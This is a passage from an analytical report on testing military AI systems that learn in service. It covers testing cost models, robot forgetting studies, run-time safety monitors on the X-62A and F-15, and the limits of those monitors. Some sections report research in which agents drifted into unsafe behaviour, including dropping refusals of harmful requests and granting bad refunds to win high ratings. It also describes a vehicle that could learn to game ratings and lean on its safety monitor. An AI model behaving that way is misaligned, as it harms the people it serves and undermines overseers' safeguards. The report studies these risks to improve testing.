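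The six weeks began when Ukraine fired the first shells, so another month of tests before that would have postponed the period when the shells were accurate without necessarily shortening it. Once the jamming has started, though, testing delays the recovery. If an army fires 100 shells a day and engineers have a fix that would restore the old accuracy, every day spent testing the fix means 64 fewer hits. Delay therefore does the most harm when an update answers something the enemy is already doing.

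In this case, people made the adaptations on both sides. Excalibur did not learn from being jammed, and Russian crews adjusted their own equipment. Much of the AI on Ukrainian drones does not learn in use either. In a March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another US research organisation, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. The software lets a drone keep flying towards its target when jamming cuts the link to its pilot. It needs a model that engineers have trained beforehand, but the model does not have to learn in flight.

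So the war is good evidence for updating weapons every few weeks, but much weaker evidence for letting them learn in service, because neither Patt's figures nor Bondar's measure how often the enemy changes faster than engineers can deliver a checked update.

### When to stop testing

This example, with invented numbers, combines the cost of testing with the cost of waiting. An army has a software update for its supply vehicles, with a 20 per cent chance of containing one serious fault. If the fault exists, each trial has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, and the engineers then remove it. If nobody finds it, it will eventually cost $50 million. A trial costs $5,000 to run and takes a tenth of a day. Each day of delay costs $20,000, so each trial costs $7,000 including the delay.

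After n trials, the chance that an existing fault is still hidden is 0.99ⁿ. The expected total cost is therefore:

7,000 × n + 0.2 × 50,000,000 × 0.99ⁿ

With no trials, this is $10 million. The first trial costs $7,000 and reduces the expected loss by 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000, so it is clearly worthwhile. Each later trial prevents slightly less, because earlier ones may already have found the fault. After n trials, the next one prevents an expected loss of 100,000 × 0.99ⁿ dollars. The army should stop when this falls below the $7,000 that the trial costs:

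100,000 × 0.99ⁿ = 7,000, so n = ln(0.07) / ln(0.99) ≈ 265

More generally, let p be the chance of a fault, q the chance that one trial finds it, L the loss it would cause, and k the full cost of a trial, including delay. Testing should stop when:

p × q × L × (1 − q)ⁿ < k

| Cost of delay per day | Loss from a hidden fault | Best number of trials | Days of testing | Chance that the army releases a faulty update |
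|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $50 million | 265 | 26.5 | 1.4% |
| $200,000 | $50 million | 138 | 13.8 | 5.0% |
| $20,000 | $5 billion | 723 | 72.3 | 0.014% |

Making delay ten times as expensive cuts the number of trials by about half. Making the fault a hundred times as harmful multiplies the number of trials by less than three, because each trial removes 1 per cent of the remaining risk and the risk shrinks quickly. Officials who disagree greatly about the stakes may therefore disagree much less about how long the test should be.

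In the first case, the 265 trials cost about $1.9 million and leave an expected loss of $0.7 million, for a total of $2.6 million. Showing that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials and cost $21 million. That is more than twice the expected loss from not testing at all. But if a fault could cost $5 billion, 3,000 trials would be far better than none.

The calculation includes the cost of all 265 trials, even if an early one reveals the fault. Testers who stop once they find it save the cost of the remaining trials, so it is worth planning slightly more trials, up to 286.

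Fixing the fault also takes time, and DOT&E's reviews suggest that programmes lose most of their time this way. If a repair takes 60 days, it costs $1.2 million at the lower cost of delay, and the best number of trials falls only from 265 to 263. At the higher cost of delay, the repair costs $12 million and the best number falls from 138 to 111. If delay cost more than about $833,000 a day, the repair would cost more than the fault. An army that considered only money would then release the update whatever the trials showed, and the only benefit of running them would be a warning to pass on to the crews.

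### What the calculation leaves out

Testers rarely know the chance of a fault, but a moderate error in estimating it matters little. If the chance is 40 per cent instead of 20, the best number of trials rises from 265 to 334. If it is 5 per cent, the number falls to 127. DOT&E found about two significant new problems per programme, which suggests that the chance is above 40 per cent for a new weapon. It may be below 5 per cent for a small update to a proven system.

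A mistake about how easily trials reveal the fault is more dangerous. Suppose each trial has only one chance in 2,000 of revealing it, perhaps because it appears only on ice at night. The first trial then prevents an expected loss of $5,000 and costs $7,000, so under the rule the army would run no trials. The expected loss is still $10 million, but this kind of trial is a poor way to reduce it, so the army should look for a better one, such as trials on ice at night.

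Testers may also not know which kind of fault they face. If any fault present is equally likely to show up in one trial in 100 or one in 1,000, the best number of trials is 274, almost the same as before. But the expected loss after those trials is $4.1 million instead of $0.7 million, because they will miss most of the faults that are hard to find.

If the army counts only its own losses, it leaves out harm to other people. Suppose a fault that costs the army $50 million would also do $200 million of harm to civilians. Counting that harm raises the number of trials from 265 to 425. People who object to putting a price on civilian deaths can set a limit on the risk instead. For example, to keep the chance of releasing a faulty update below one in 10,000, the army would need 757 trials, however much the delay cost.

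Early use also teaches engineers things that trials do not, and delay postpones that learning. If each day of use gave engineers recordings worth $30,000 in later improvements, the cost of delay would rise from $20,000 to $50,000 a day, and the best number of trials would fall from 265 to 230. RAND similarly argues that driverless cars improve faster when more of them are on the road.

Releasing the update to only part of the fleet does not always help. Suppose a tenth of the vehicles receive it early, and both the benefit and the possible loss are a tenth as large. For those vehicles, waiting for one more trial costs $200 in delay and prevents an expected loss of 10,000 × 0.99ⁿ dollars. Waiting remains the better choice until trial 390, long after the army would have stopped testing and released the update to everyone. A partial release helps when the fault can be noticed from a cheap problem,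 such as a few stuck vehicles, before it causes an expensive accident. If the first sign of the fault is a collision with a crowd, a partial release only delays the collision.

The calculation also covers only one update, but the army may have to make the same decision every week for a system that learns. Suppose each small change has a 1 per cent chance of containing the $50 million fault. The first field trial then prevents an expected loss of $5,000, which is less than the trial costs, so testing any one change in the field is not worthwhile. But if the army releases 50 such changes a year untested, it accepts an expected loss of $25 million a year.

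The army could test several changes together, which spreads the cost of a trial but delays the earlier changes. It could also use cheaper, simulated trials. If a simulated trial costs $10 and takes ten seconds, its full cost, including delay, is about $12. Even if each one is a tenth as likely as a field trial to reveal the fault, the army should run about 3,700 of them on each change. They would take just over ten hours and, if the simulator can reproduce the fault, would find it about 97 per cent of the time.

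## How learning systems get worse after release

An army needs some idea of how often learned changes do harm before it can decide how long to test them. Recent experiments on robots, image-recognition models and language-model agents give some evidence. Learning in service can wipe out an old skill, or it can raise a robot's success rate to nearly 100 per cent. The same method can do either, depending on how much experience it has to learn from. Repeating earlier tests would have caught most but not all of the losses.

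Most of this evidence is new. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, most AI models at that time did not learn by themselves in the field. The study's committee expected models to improve as they took in more operational data, but warned that corrupted data could make them much worse. Since then, researchers have let fleets of up to 96 robots learn while working.

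### How an update damages a skill it was not meant to touch

Most machine-learning models learn through gradient updates. The model makes a prediction, and a training program compares it with the right answer. For each parameter, the program calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and moves the parameter in that direction. The calculation uses only the current examples, so the update can change a parameter that another skill depends on.

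Suppose a vehicle gives every object a danger score of 0.5 × height + 0.5 × warmth, where each feature is either 0 or 1, and brakes if the score is at least 0.8. A person is tall and warm, and so scores 1. Tall grass is cold and scores 0.5, although the right score is 0. The vehicle then spends a month in tall grass. Each update lowers only the weight on height, because grass has no warmth and changing the weight on warmth would not affect its score. Once the weight on height reaches 0, the vehicle scores grass correctly, but a person scores only 0.5, so the vehicle no longer brakes for people.

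Weights of 0 for height and 1 for warmth would have been right for both. The updates would have reached these weights if the training examples had included some people. Engineers therefore often mix stored examples of old tasks into new training, a method called experience replay.

Replay can protect only the skills that the stored examples cover. If a vehicle trains on its latest 1,000 trips and meets a crowd on one trip in 500, its training data will contain no crowds about 14 per cent of the time.

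A learning system also influences which examples it gets. The vehicle that avoided brown ground, for instance, never collected the data that would have shown the ground was safe. The problem is worse when nobody supplies the right answers and the system trains on its own predictions. If it mistakes a tractor for a tank, training on that answer makes it more confident that the next tractor is a tank.

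Corrupted input can do lasting harm to a learning system. When somebody cleans a dirty lens, a fixed model stops making the mistakes the dirt caused, but a learning model may keep what it learned from the dirty images. The National Academies regard deliberate corruption by an enemy as especially serious if nobody detects it.

### Robots that learn one task after another

Real robot arms can forget most of what they have learned when they are trained on new tasks. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026), Zhu, Hong and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, on five single-arm tasks in turn. They scored each task from 0 to 100 by how much of it the robot completed. After the fifth task, the average score was 31.4, and the robot could no longer do any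 part of the second task. When they also replayed data from earlier tasks during training, the average was 97.2. Training a separate model for each task gave an average of 86.9, so learning the tasks in sequence with replay had helped.

The robot needed to keep only 2 per cent of the old demonstrations to prevent any average loss, but keeping 0.2 per cent left a loss of about nine points.

Results from simulated robots are similar. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, taught two large pretrained models a series of ten tasks. On one set of tasks, success on earlier tasks fell by 70 and 75 percentage points without replay, but barely changed with it. Across four sets of tasks, smaller models trained from scratch lost 13 to 25 points on average even with replay, so older studies of such models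 are a poor guide to how much large pretrained models forget. Liu and colleagues also found that a little retraining quickly restored lost skills, so this kind of damage may take little work to repair once somebody notices it.

A tester who repeated the old tasks would notice forgetting at once. But Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, found a loss that this regression test would miss. They repeated the simulated experiment with replay, using one of the same models, and confirmed that the model forgot almost nothing. Then they tested it on slightly altered versions of the old tasks, with changes such as different lighting, a moved camera, a reworded instruction or another starting position for the arm.

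| Set of ten tasks | Loss on the original tasks | Loss on altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Same object, different places | 3 points | 40 points |
| Different objects | None | 48 points |
| Different goals | None | 42 points |
| Longer, mixed tasks | None | 16 points |

The losses are average drops in the success rate after the robot learned later tasks. Success on the altered versions often fell to about zero after only one or two more tasks. The loss on the longer tasks was probably smaller because the robot started out so bad at the altered versions.

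The stored examples and the repeated tests both came from the original scenes, so replay kept the robot good at exactly what the testers would check. Similarly, a supply vehicle could pass its usual test course after every update while losing the ability to drive that course at dusk.

Testers can look for this by keeping altered versions of old tests and never letting the system train on them, but this adds a lot of work. Altering 40 tasks in seven ways creates 280 extra tests to run on every new version of the system, and each test needs several trials.

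Ruiz and colleagues used only one model and one training run for each set of tasks, so the size of the loss could be quite different with another model or run. They also did not compare replay with other ways of training on the same altered scenes, so the experiment does not show that replay caused the loss.

### Robots that improve while they work

The benefits of learning in service can be just as large. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 16 two-armed robots practise eight tasks, from restocking shelves to making tea, while a central computer trained one shared model on their experience. The model's average score, out of 1, was 0.76 after learning from human demonstrations, 0.88 after further training on stored data, and 0.95 after four hours of learning at work. The gain was greatest on tasks that took several minutes, and performance did not fall on any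 task during those four hours.

The conditions were favourable because people corrected the robots when needed and the computer mixed older data into the training. Wang and colleagues note that their method does not explicitly model safety. A robot that finishes making the tea more often might still knock over more cups.

This kind of learning lies between offline retraining and dynamic learning. Every version is a fixed copy that someone could test, but the robots receive new versions while they work, without waiting for a test.

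*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a larger experiment, in which robots learned from their own successful runs. People first trained a model for each task through demonstrations and corrections. After that, people only reset the scene and recorded whether each run succeeded. The researchers then tested each model 120 times on two robots that were not used in the learning.

| Task | Success before | After learning, smallest fleet | After learning, largest fleet |
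|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3% | 96.7% (4 robots) | 99.2% (16 robots) |
| Folding clothes | 85.8% | 83.3% (4 robots) | 98.3% (16 robots) |
| Charging a phone | 60.0% | 40.0% (2 robots) | 97.5% (16 robots) |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7% | 75.0% (8 robots) | 93.3% (32 robots) |
| Packaging a phone | 79.2% | 50.8% (4 robots) | 98.3% (96 robots) |

The largest fleet improved on every task, and on packaging it did much better than people operating the robots by remote control, who succeeded 75 per cent of the time. But the smallest fleet ended below its starting point on all five tasks. The falls for charging and packaging are too large to be chance, though those for flowers and clothes could be.

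Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so a small fleet had less data to learn from. The researchers suggest that the small fleet's successful runs may not have covered enough of the situations in which it failed. A vehicle that learns alone is a fleet of one, so it may be even more prone to this problem. However, the experiment does not show whether four robots would have done as well as 96 if they had worked 24 times as long.

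A system can get worse even when it learns only from its successes. With 16 robots, the full method, which finds successful runs that resemble recent failures and trains on them more often, reached 86.7 per cent on phone packaging. When the researchers switched this off and the robots learned equally from all their successes, the model fell from 79.2 per cent to 64.2 per cent, though nobody had corrupted the data. A likely reason is that most successes come from easy situations, so the model gets little practice at the hard ones.

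Faster updates did not always help. The robots reached 86.7 per cent with a new version every 500 training steps, but 75 per cent with one every 100 steps.

Repeating the packaging test would easily reveal a fall from 79 to 51 per cent, but a smaller fall is harder to detect. The eight-robot fleet ended at 70.8 per cent, with 85 successes in 120 trials instead of 95. A difference that large would arise by chance about 14 per cent of the time even if the model had not changed. The best result is uncertain too, because two failures in 120 trials are consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 6 per cent, far above the limit of one failure in 1,000 trips that an army might set for a supply vehicle.

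Each model in *Learning from Fleet Experience* also learned only one task, so the tests could not show whether it had lost others. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) could have a similar gap. It presents robots whose success rate rose from 38.3 to 50.0 per cent on three real tasks. Their software adopts a new model only after it has improved the skills it was trained for, which is sensible but would not by itself reveal damage to other skills.

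This learning also took the 96 robots 9,834 attempts in one run, including failures. A robot that fails to pack a phone can try again, but a weapon or a vehicle among pedestrians cannot make thousands of attempts with so little risk of harm.

### Image models that adapt without being told the answers

A system on patrol usually has to learn without being given the right answers. Researchers study this problem as test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts its own parameters as it sees new images. Many of these methods train the model to be more confident in its own guesses. This helps the model adapt to new conditions if the guesses are mostly right, but if too many are wrong, the errors build on one another until the model gives the same few answers whatever the image shows.

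In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) compared models that adapt during use with a frozen one on long streams of images whose quality kept changing. The table gives the share of images each model classified correctly.

| Model | Easy stream | Medium stream | Hard stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ETA, which has no safeguard against collapse | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
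| RoTTA, also without a safeguard | 2.3% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| ROID, which has a safeguard | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with the method of Lim and colleagues | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

The frozen model, whose parameters never changed, became nearly useless as the images got worse. The best adapting models performed much better. Of the 14 adapting models in the full comparison, ten beat the frozen one on the easy stream, but only seven did on the hard stream, where the frozen model performed worst.

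The effect of learning also depends on the starting model. A stronger model tested by Lim and colleagues classified 54.9 per cent of the easy stream correctly while frozen. ETA, which had improved the weaker model by nine points, reduced this to 45.1 per cent. The best version of ROID raised it by less than seven points, compared with more than 17 for the weaker model. An army with a good fixed model therefore has less to gain from this kind of learning, and may risk a larger loss of accuracy.

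Some gains lasted in another test, in which the models went through the same four kinds of image damage 20 times. The frozen model's accuracy stayed at about 3.1 per cent, while the accuracy of ROID with the new method rose from 35.7 per cent on the first pass to 43.0 per cent on the last. The test was bound to favour adaptation, though, because the researchers had picked kinds of damage on which the frozen model scored below 10 per cent.

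This kind of repetition is common outside the laboratory, where night and rain recur. *SloMo-Fast* (2025) gives the example of a car that adapts to night, returns to its original model during the day and then has to adapt to night again. Its cyclic test checks whether a model can adapt to new conditions without losing what it learned about old ones.

A regression test with a few hundred labelled images would reveal a complete collapse, if someone ran it before the model did any harm. A slow decline is easier to miss. On a set of images in different styles, ETA's accuracy fell from 41.2 per cent on its first pass to 34.2 per cent on its twentieth, while the frozen original scored 32.5 per cent throughout. A tester who compared ETA only with the frozen original would have passed it each time, even though it had lost most of its gains. Comparing it with its own earlier versions as well would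 have shown the decline.

Classifying single images is much simpler than driving. A vehicle's cameras record the same object many times as the vehicle approaches, and their images can be combined with data from other sensors, so one wrong classification may not matter. But a collapsed model is wrong about nearly everything, and more pictures of the same object will not correct its errors.

### Agents that change through memory and self-training

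An agent built on a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can change by retraining that model, by storing notes on past work, or by altering its software tools and the order of its steps. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents that changed in these ways became less safe.

One coding agent stored lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming work while its underlying model stayed fixed. With these lessons added to its prompt, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Separating the effect of the lessons from that of a longer prompt would require also testing the agent with unrelated text of the same length.

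In another experiment, a program reorganised an agent's working steps to make it better at coding. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The researchers had chosen the arrangement that did best at coding, so a tester who repeated only the coding tests would have approved it. Repeating the safety tests would have revealed the drop in refusals.

How quickly the damage appears depends on which part of the system changes. Shao and colleagues retrained two models on tasks the models had generated themselves, checked their safety every ten steps, and found that it declined gradually over 200 steps. A simulated customer-service agent with a memory was stable for 50 rounds of conversation. Then it granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. Tests every ten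 rounds caught this, but with tests every 50 rounds, the agent could have kept handing out refunds for up to 40 more rounds.

The researchers also wrote 40 cases in which an agent's stored experience favoured an action that was bad for the customer or the business. Leading models took the bad action in more than 60 per cent of these cases, and never did so when the stored experience was removed. This shows that good models can learn the wrong lesson from past success, but not how often they would do so in ordinary work, because the researchers designed the stored experience to favour the bad action. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

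Some of the experiments had no earlier version to compare against. For example, agents that wrote and reused their own tools behaved unsafely in about 65 per cent of cases. That rate is high, but it is not evidence that learning made the agents worse.

### What the agents can tell us about vehicles

Richard and colleagues report that in June 2026 the US Department of War launched "Agent Network", in which AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The results on memory apply fairly directly to these agents if they keep notes on earlier work.

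These results apply less directly to a driverless vehicle. The coding agent mainly got worse at refusing harmful requests, and a supply vehicle that chooses routes receives no such requests, so there is no reason to expect its braking to get worse by the same 45 percentage points. The evidence on forgetting in robot arms is more relevant because the models controlling the arms also turn camera images into movements, although an arm on a table moves slowly and does not face an enemy.

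The two fields are getting closer, however. The robot models in these experiments were developed from models trained on images and text, and the robots in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* have a vision-language model that learns when to use the movement model and how to instruct it. A vehicle built this way could learn a bad rule in its planner while its driving skills stayed the same.

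A vehicle that learns in use can get better at what people reward and worse at something they have stopped checking. Suppose a crew rates every trip, and the vehicle once gets a top rating for arriving early after passing very close to some pedestrians. It may learn to pass close to people. Its trips would then become faster and its ratings would rise, so testers would need to measure its distance from people separately.

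## Whether monitors and run-time limits can stand in for testing

A vehicle that has learned to pass close to pedestrians can still avoid hitting them if a second program measures the distance and brakes in time, an approach called run-time assurance. The second program stays the same while the vehicle learns, so testers could check it thoroughly once and then test each learned change more lightly. The Department of Defense describes this program as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software, meaning it always responds to the same inputs in the same way.

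Flight trials since 2006 suggest that run-time limits can keep an aircraft safe while its software changes. But they protect only against dangers that engineers have defined in advance. They can replace some safety tests, but very few tests of whether a system does its job well.

### How run-time assurance works

A driverless supply vehicle would go through these steps many times a second:

1. The learning controller, which nobody has verified, proposes a speed and a direction.
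2. A monitor calculates whether the vehicle could still avoid every defined danger after acting on the proposal.
3. If it could, the proposal goes to the engine, steering and brakes unchanged.
4. If it could not, a verified backup controller takes over, for example by braking in a straight line.
5. The learning controller gets control back once the danger has passed, or once a person allows it.

The switch has to come while the backup can still succeed. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). Its sensors and computers need half a second to detect an obstacle and apply the brakes, which then reduce its speed by 5 metres per second every second. It will stop in:

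15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 5) = 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres

Switching at 30 metres would still be too late if the learning controller accelerated during that half second. At an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the vehicle would reach 16 metres per second and need about 33.4 metres to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at about 21 km/h. The monitor therefore has to allow for the worst command the learning controller could give during the delay. The rule then still works after the controller has learned something new.

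Whether the rule works also depends on the ground. On mud, the brakes might slow the vehicle by only 3 metres per second each second, and a vehicle that started braking at 33.4 metres would hit the obstacle at about 36 km/h. A limit of about 50 metres would prevent this, but on dry roads the vehicle would then brake for many obstacles it could easily have driven round.

The monitor has to detect the obstacle, too. If it relies on the vehicle's learned vision, it will miss any obstacle the vision model no longer recognizes. A separate laser rangefinder avoids this problem, but the monitor may then stop the vehicle for tall grass.

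### A fighter pilot who tried to break the limits

Aircraft need a more general version of the stopping-distance rule. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre immediately. The aircraft can safely continue if the manoeuvre would keep it within every limit and leave it in a condition that the backup could maintain indefinitely. In the trials, the backup was a level 180-degree turn.

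Their system blends the two sets of commands instead of switching abruptly. Let m be the smallest safety margin predicted during the backup manoeuvre, and β a number that engineers choose. The backup's share of control is:

λ = e^(−βm)

At the edge of the safe region, the margin m is 0 and the backup has full control. With β = 2, a margin of 1 gives the backup about 14 per cent of the control, and a margin of 3 gives it almost none.

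In September 2024, the US Air Force Test Pilot School ran 14 tests of the system over five flights of the X-62A, a modified F-16. A human pilot tried to fly through a floor at 18,700 feet, a ceiling at 22,700 feet and the edge of a closed area, and the system prevented it each time. This was a demanding test of the limits, but an AI controller might give faster or stranger commands than a person.

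The system sometimes let the force on the pilot exceed the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g, because the engineers had used a simplified model of the aircraft's controls. It also stepped in earlier than necessary near the floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a limit.

Fourteen successes alone are consistent with a failure rate of up to 19 per cent. The stronger evidence is a mathematical proof that the method keeps an aircraft within its limits, but it applies to a simplified model that leaves out wind and treats the aircraft as a single point. Singletary also runs a company that develops this kind of technology.

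### How much testing a monitor saves

To show that a vehicle without a monitor has fewer than one accident in 100,000 trips, testers would need about 300,000 accident-free trips for each new version. If the vehicle has a monitor, an accident happens only when the learning controller does something dangerous and the monitor or backup fails to prevent the harm.

If the first happens on fewer than one trip in 100, and the second on fewer than one such occasion in 1,000, the accident rate is below:

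1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

Testers can show the first claim with 299 trips on which the monitor never has to act. The second takes about 3,000 staged dangers that the monitor and backup handle correctly, but testers need to stage these only once. A year of twelve updates then takes about 6,600 trials instead of 3.6 million. Each claim holds with 95 per cent confidence, so both hold together with at least 90 per cent confidence.

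The calculation assumes that the monitor handles the dangers a new version creates as well as it handled those staged in testing. But a vehicle that learns to take blind corners faster may create dangers that no tester staged. Tests with deliberately bad commands, like those of the fighter pilot, reduce this risk.

The accident rate also still depends on the learning controller's behaviour. If a change to the controller means the monitor has to intervene on one trip in five instead of one in 100, the accident rate could rise from one in 100,000 trips to one in 5,000. Learning may even encourage such a change, because a vehicle that earns good ratings for arriving early, and loses nothing when the monitor brakes, could learn to drive fast and rely on the monitor to brake. Engineers can discourage this by counting every intervention as a failure during learning.

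### The F-15 that learned in flight

In 2006, NASA pilots flew a modified F-15 with neural networks that learned in flight and adjusted the controls, as Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*. The networks were meant to help pilots keep control of a damaged aircraft. Engineers simulated damage by freezing one of the two tail surfaces that control pitch and roll, or by making the aircraft less stable. Three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, then updated their parameters 80 times a second to make the aircraft respond normally again.

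The networks ran on a single computer. The main control software and the safety limits ran on four redundant channels and met a higher software standard, according to *F-15 IFCS*, a presentation by Bosworth, the project's chief engineer. If the networks' computer failed, the redundant channels could therefore still limit its commands or disconnect it.

The monitor, called a floating limiter, had two sets of limits. If a network's command crossed the fixed outer limits, the system disengaged at once. A narrower window inside those limits moved slowly with the command. The network could therefore build up a large adjustment gradually, which a damaged aircraft might need, but a sudden adjustment was stopped at the edge of the window. If the command stayed at the edge too long, the system disengaged.

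Bomben and colleagues report no unnecessary disengagements in normal flying and a few when the pilots flew aggressively. That is a good result for a monitor, but pilots may need to fly aggressively in combat.

The learning itself had mixed results. Two pilots flew in formation with the tail surface frozen in three positions and rated how precisely they could hold their place, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, give these ratings:

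| Frozen position | Pilot A, learning off | Pilot A, learning on | Pilot B, learning off | Pilot B, learning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pilot B's two ratings of 7 came from a rolling oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses fell out of step. The networks introduced this problem, though they generally improved the response in pitch. The pilots were also learning, which makes the comparison harder. Pilot A had given the first row a 5 on an earlier flight without the networks, then a 3 after more practice.

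The networks helped more clearly when engineers made the aircraft less stable. In the most severe case that pilots flew with learning both off and on, the control system's response could weaken by about 18 per cent with learning off, and about 44 per cent with it on, before the aircraft became unstable. These percentages follow from measurements in Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*.

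But the parameters did not settle. When a pilot repeated a demanding manoeuvre, they changed again, and one reached its limit. Bosworth warns that continued changes could eventually make the controls interact badly with vibrations in the airframe. To analyse the aircraft, engineers had to fix the parameters at an average value, which he calls "somewhat arbitrary". They faced the snapshot problem even with a network small enough for them to examine every parameter. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, a later paper by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, describes improvements to the learning system.

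The project also shows that a monitor may need to be tested more than once. Engineers wanted an onboard monitor for the forces on the aircraft's structure, but the model was too large for the flight computer's memory. It was also not accurate enough, and they had to keep adjusting its limits after flights. If the model had been on board, each adjustment would have required new flight software and new tests. They used the model on the ground instead, and planned flights to keep the predicted forces within 70 per cent of what the structure could bear. The force on the ailerons still reached 84 per cent at times.

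### The X-62A and its 100,000 changed lines

The best-known case of rapid change under fixed limits is Air Combat Evolution, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Machine-learning software flew the X-62A and eventually fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, and DefenseScoop (2024) both report that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. DefenseScoop dates the flights from December 2022 to September 2023.

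That is an average of nearly 4,800 lines per flight. The line count doesn't measure how much the aircraft's behaviour changed, because one line can reverse a decision that a thousand others would leave the same.

The published accounts describe learning between flights, not during them. Developers uploaded their AI software to the aircraft before the first flights, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes how pilots suggested a rule for approaching a target at a safer speed, the company's engineers built it into the AI's training, and the AI flew more precisely in later tests. The programme is therefore evidence that a fixed monitor can support frequent offline retraining, while the F-15 is better evidence on dynamic learning.

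Throughout these changes, the X-62A kept an older system of "safety trips". The Air Current reports that the system monitors over 200 limits and that engineers first proved it in the late 1990s. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said that after a trip things "still look like they're going bad initially", but then slowly improve. Because of the trips, the school could classify every flight as no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

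The safety pilots never had to take over from the AI in 21 flights, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*. This is encouraging, but 21 flights is a small number. In the dogfights, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at a combined speed of 1,200 miles an hour. If they had been flying straight at each other, they would have met in just over a second, which leaves a human little time to take over.

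The monitor did not replace other tests. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that teams ran their software first in simulation, then with the real hardware in a simulator, before they flew it. The safety trips let engineers fly software they could not fully verify, and change it quickly. In some cases they switched from one team's algorithms to another's in minutes and flew both within hours, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory.

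In April 2026, the Air Force's Test Pilot School ran two programmes on the X-62A at once, as Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. In one, an AI agent used a live infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts over eight flights. In the other, engineers added another supplier's autonomous software and evaluated safety limits that operators can set. The two programmes took about three months, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*. Earlier in the year, Lockheed Martin said its engineers had tested updates to missile-evasion software "in hours" before sending them to the aircraft, as The Aviationist (2026) reports.

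Adjustable limits are useful because a safe altitude over a desert may be too low over mountains. But setting the minimum altitude at 500 feet instead of 5,000 changes the monitor, so testers also need to check the range of settings and what happens when someone chooses a bad one.

The X-62A carries a safety pilot, but an uncrewed aircraft needs a backup that can fly home or land without a pilot. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* describes a planned trial of a neural-network wingman that still relied on a safety pilot as well as the automatic backup. The trial's designers also restricted flights to daylight, planned every scenario in advance and left enough space between the aircraft for the pilot to recover.

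### Dangers that no limit covers

The vehicle that learned to avoid brown ground would never set off a monitor that checks distance, speed and tilt, because its detours are physically safe. Engineers could add a limit on the length of detours, but only after somebody had thought of the problem.

Something similar happened in the X-62A trials of blended control. The system enforced the limits that Singletary and colleagues gave it on height, position and g-force, but these did not include a limit on speed. The researchers report that the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests, and suggest limits on its pitch and the angle at which its wings meet the air.

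Target choice is much harder to monitor than height. To check whether a learned model has mistaken a tractor for a tank, a monitor would have to recognise tanks more reliably than the model does and still be simple enough to verify. If engineers had such a program, they would use it to choose the targets. Engineers can still limit where a weapon may fire, for how long and how many times. These limits reduce the harm from a bad choice but do not improve the choice itself, so they will not protect a school inside the permitted area.

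A backup also needs a safe action to switch to. A delivery robot can stop, but a supply vehicle that stops under fire may lose its crew, and a missile-defence system that holds fire may let a missile through. For these systems, engineers designing the backup have to choose which danger to accept.

The Department of Defense claims too much when it writes that run-time assurance "ensures the ethical deployment of autonomous systems" by enforcing predefined limits. It also suggests that machine learning could help a monitor recognise unusual behaviour. A learned monitor may be useful for raising an alarm, but one with authority to take control would need much the same testing as the system it monitors.

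### Recording how a system reaches its decisions

Some faults that no run-time limit covers show up in a system's internal records. Engineers build in tools that record what the sensors measured, how the system represented its surroundings and how it chose an action, a method the Department of Defense calls "cognitive instrumentation". For the vehicle that avoided brown ground, these records could show whether its vision or its route planner had changed.

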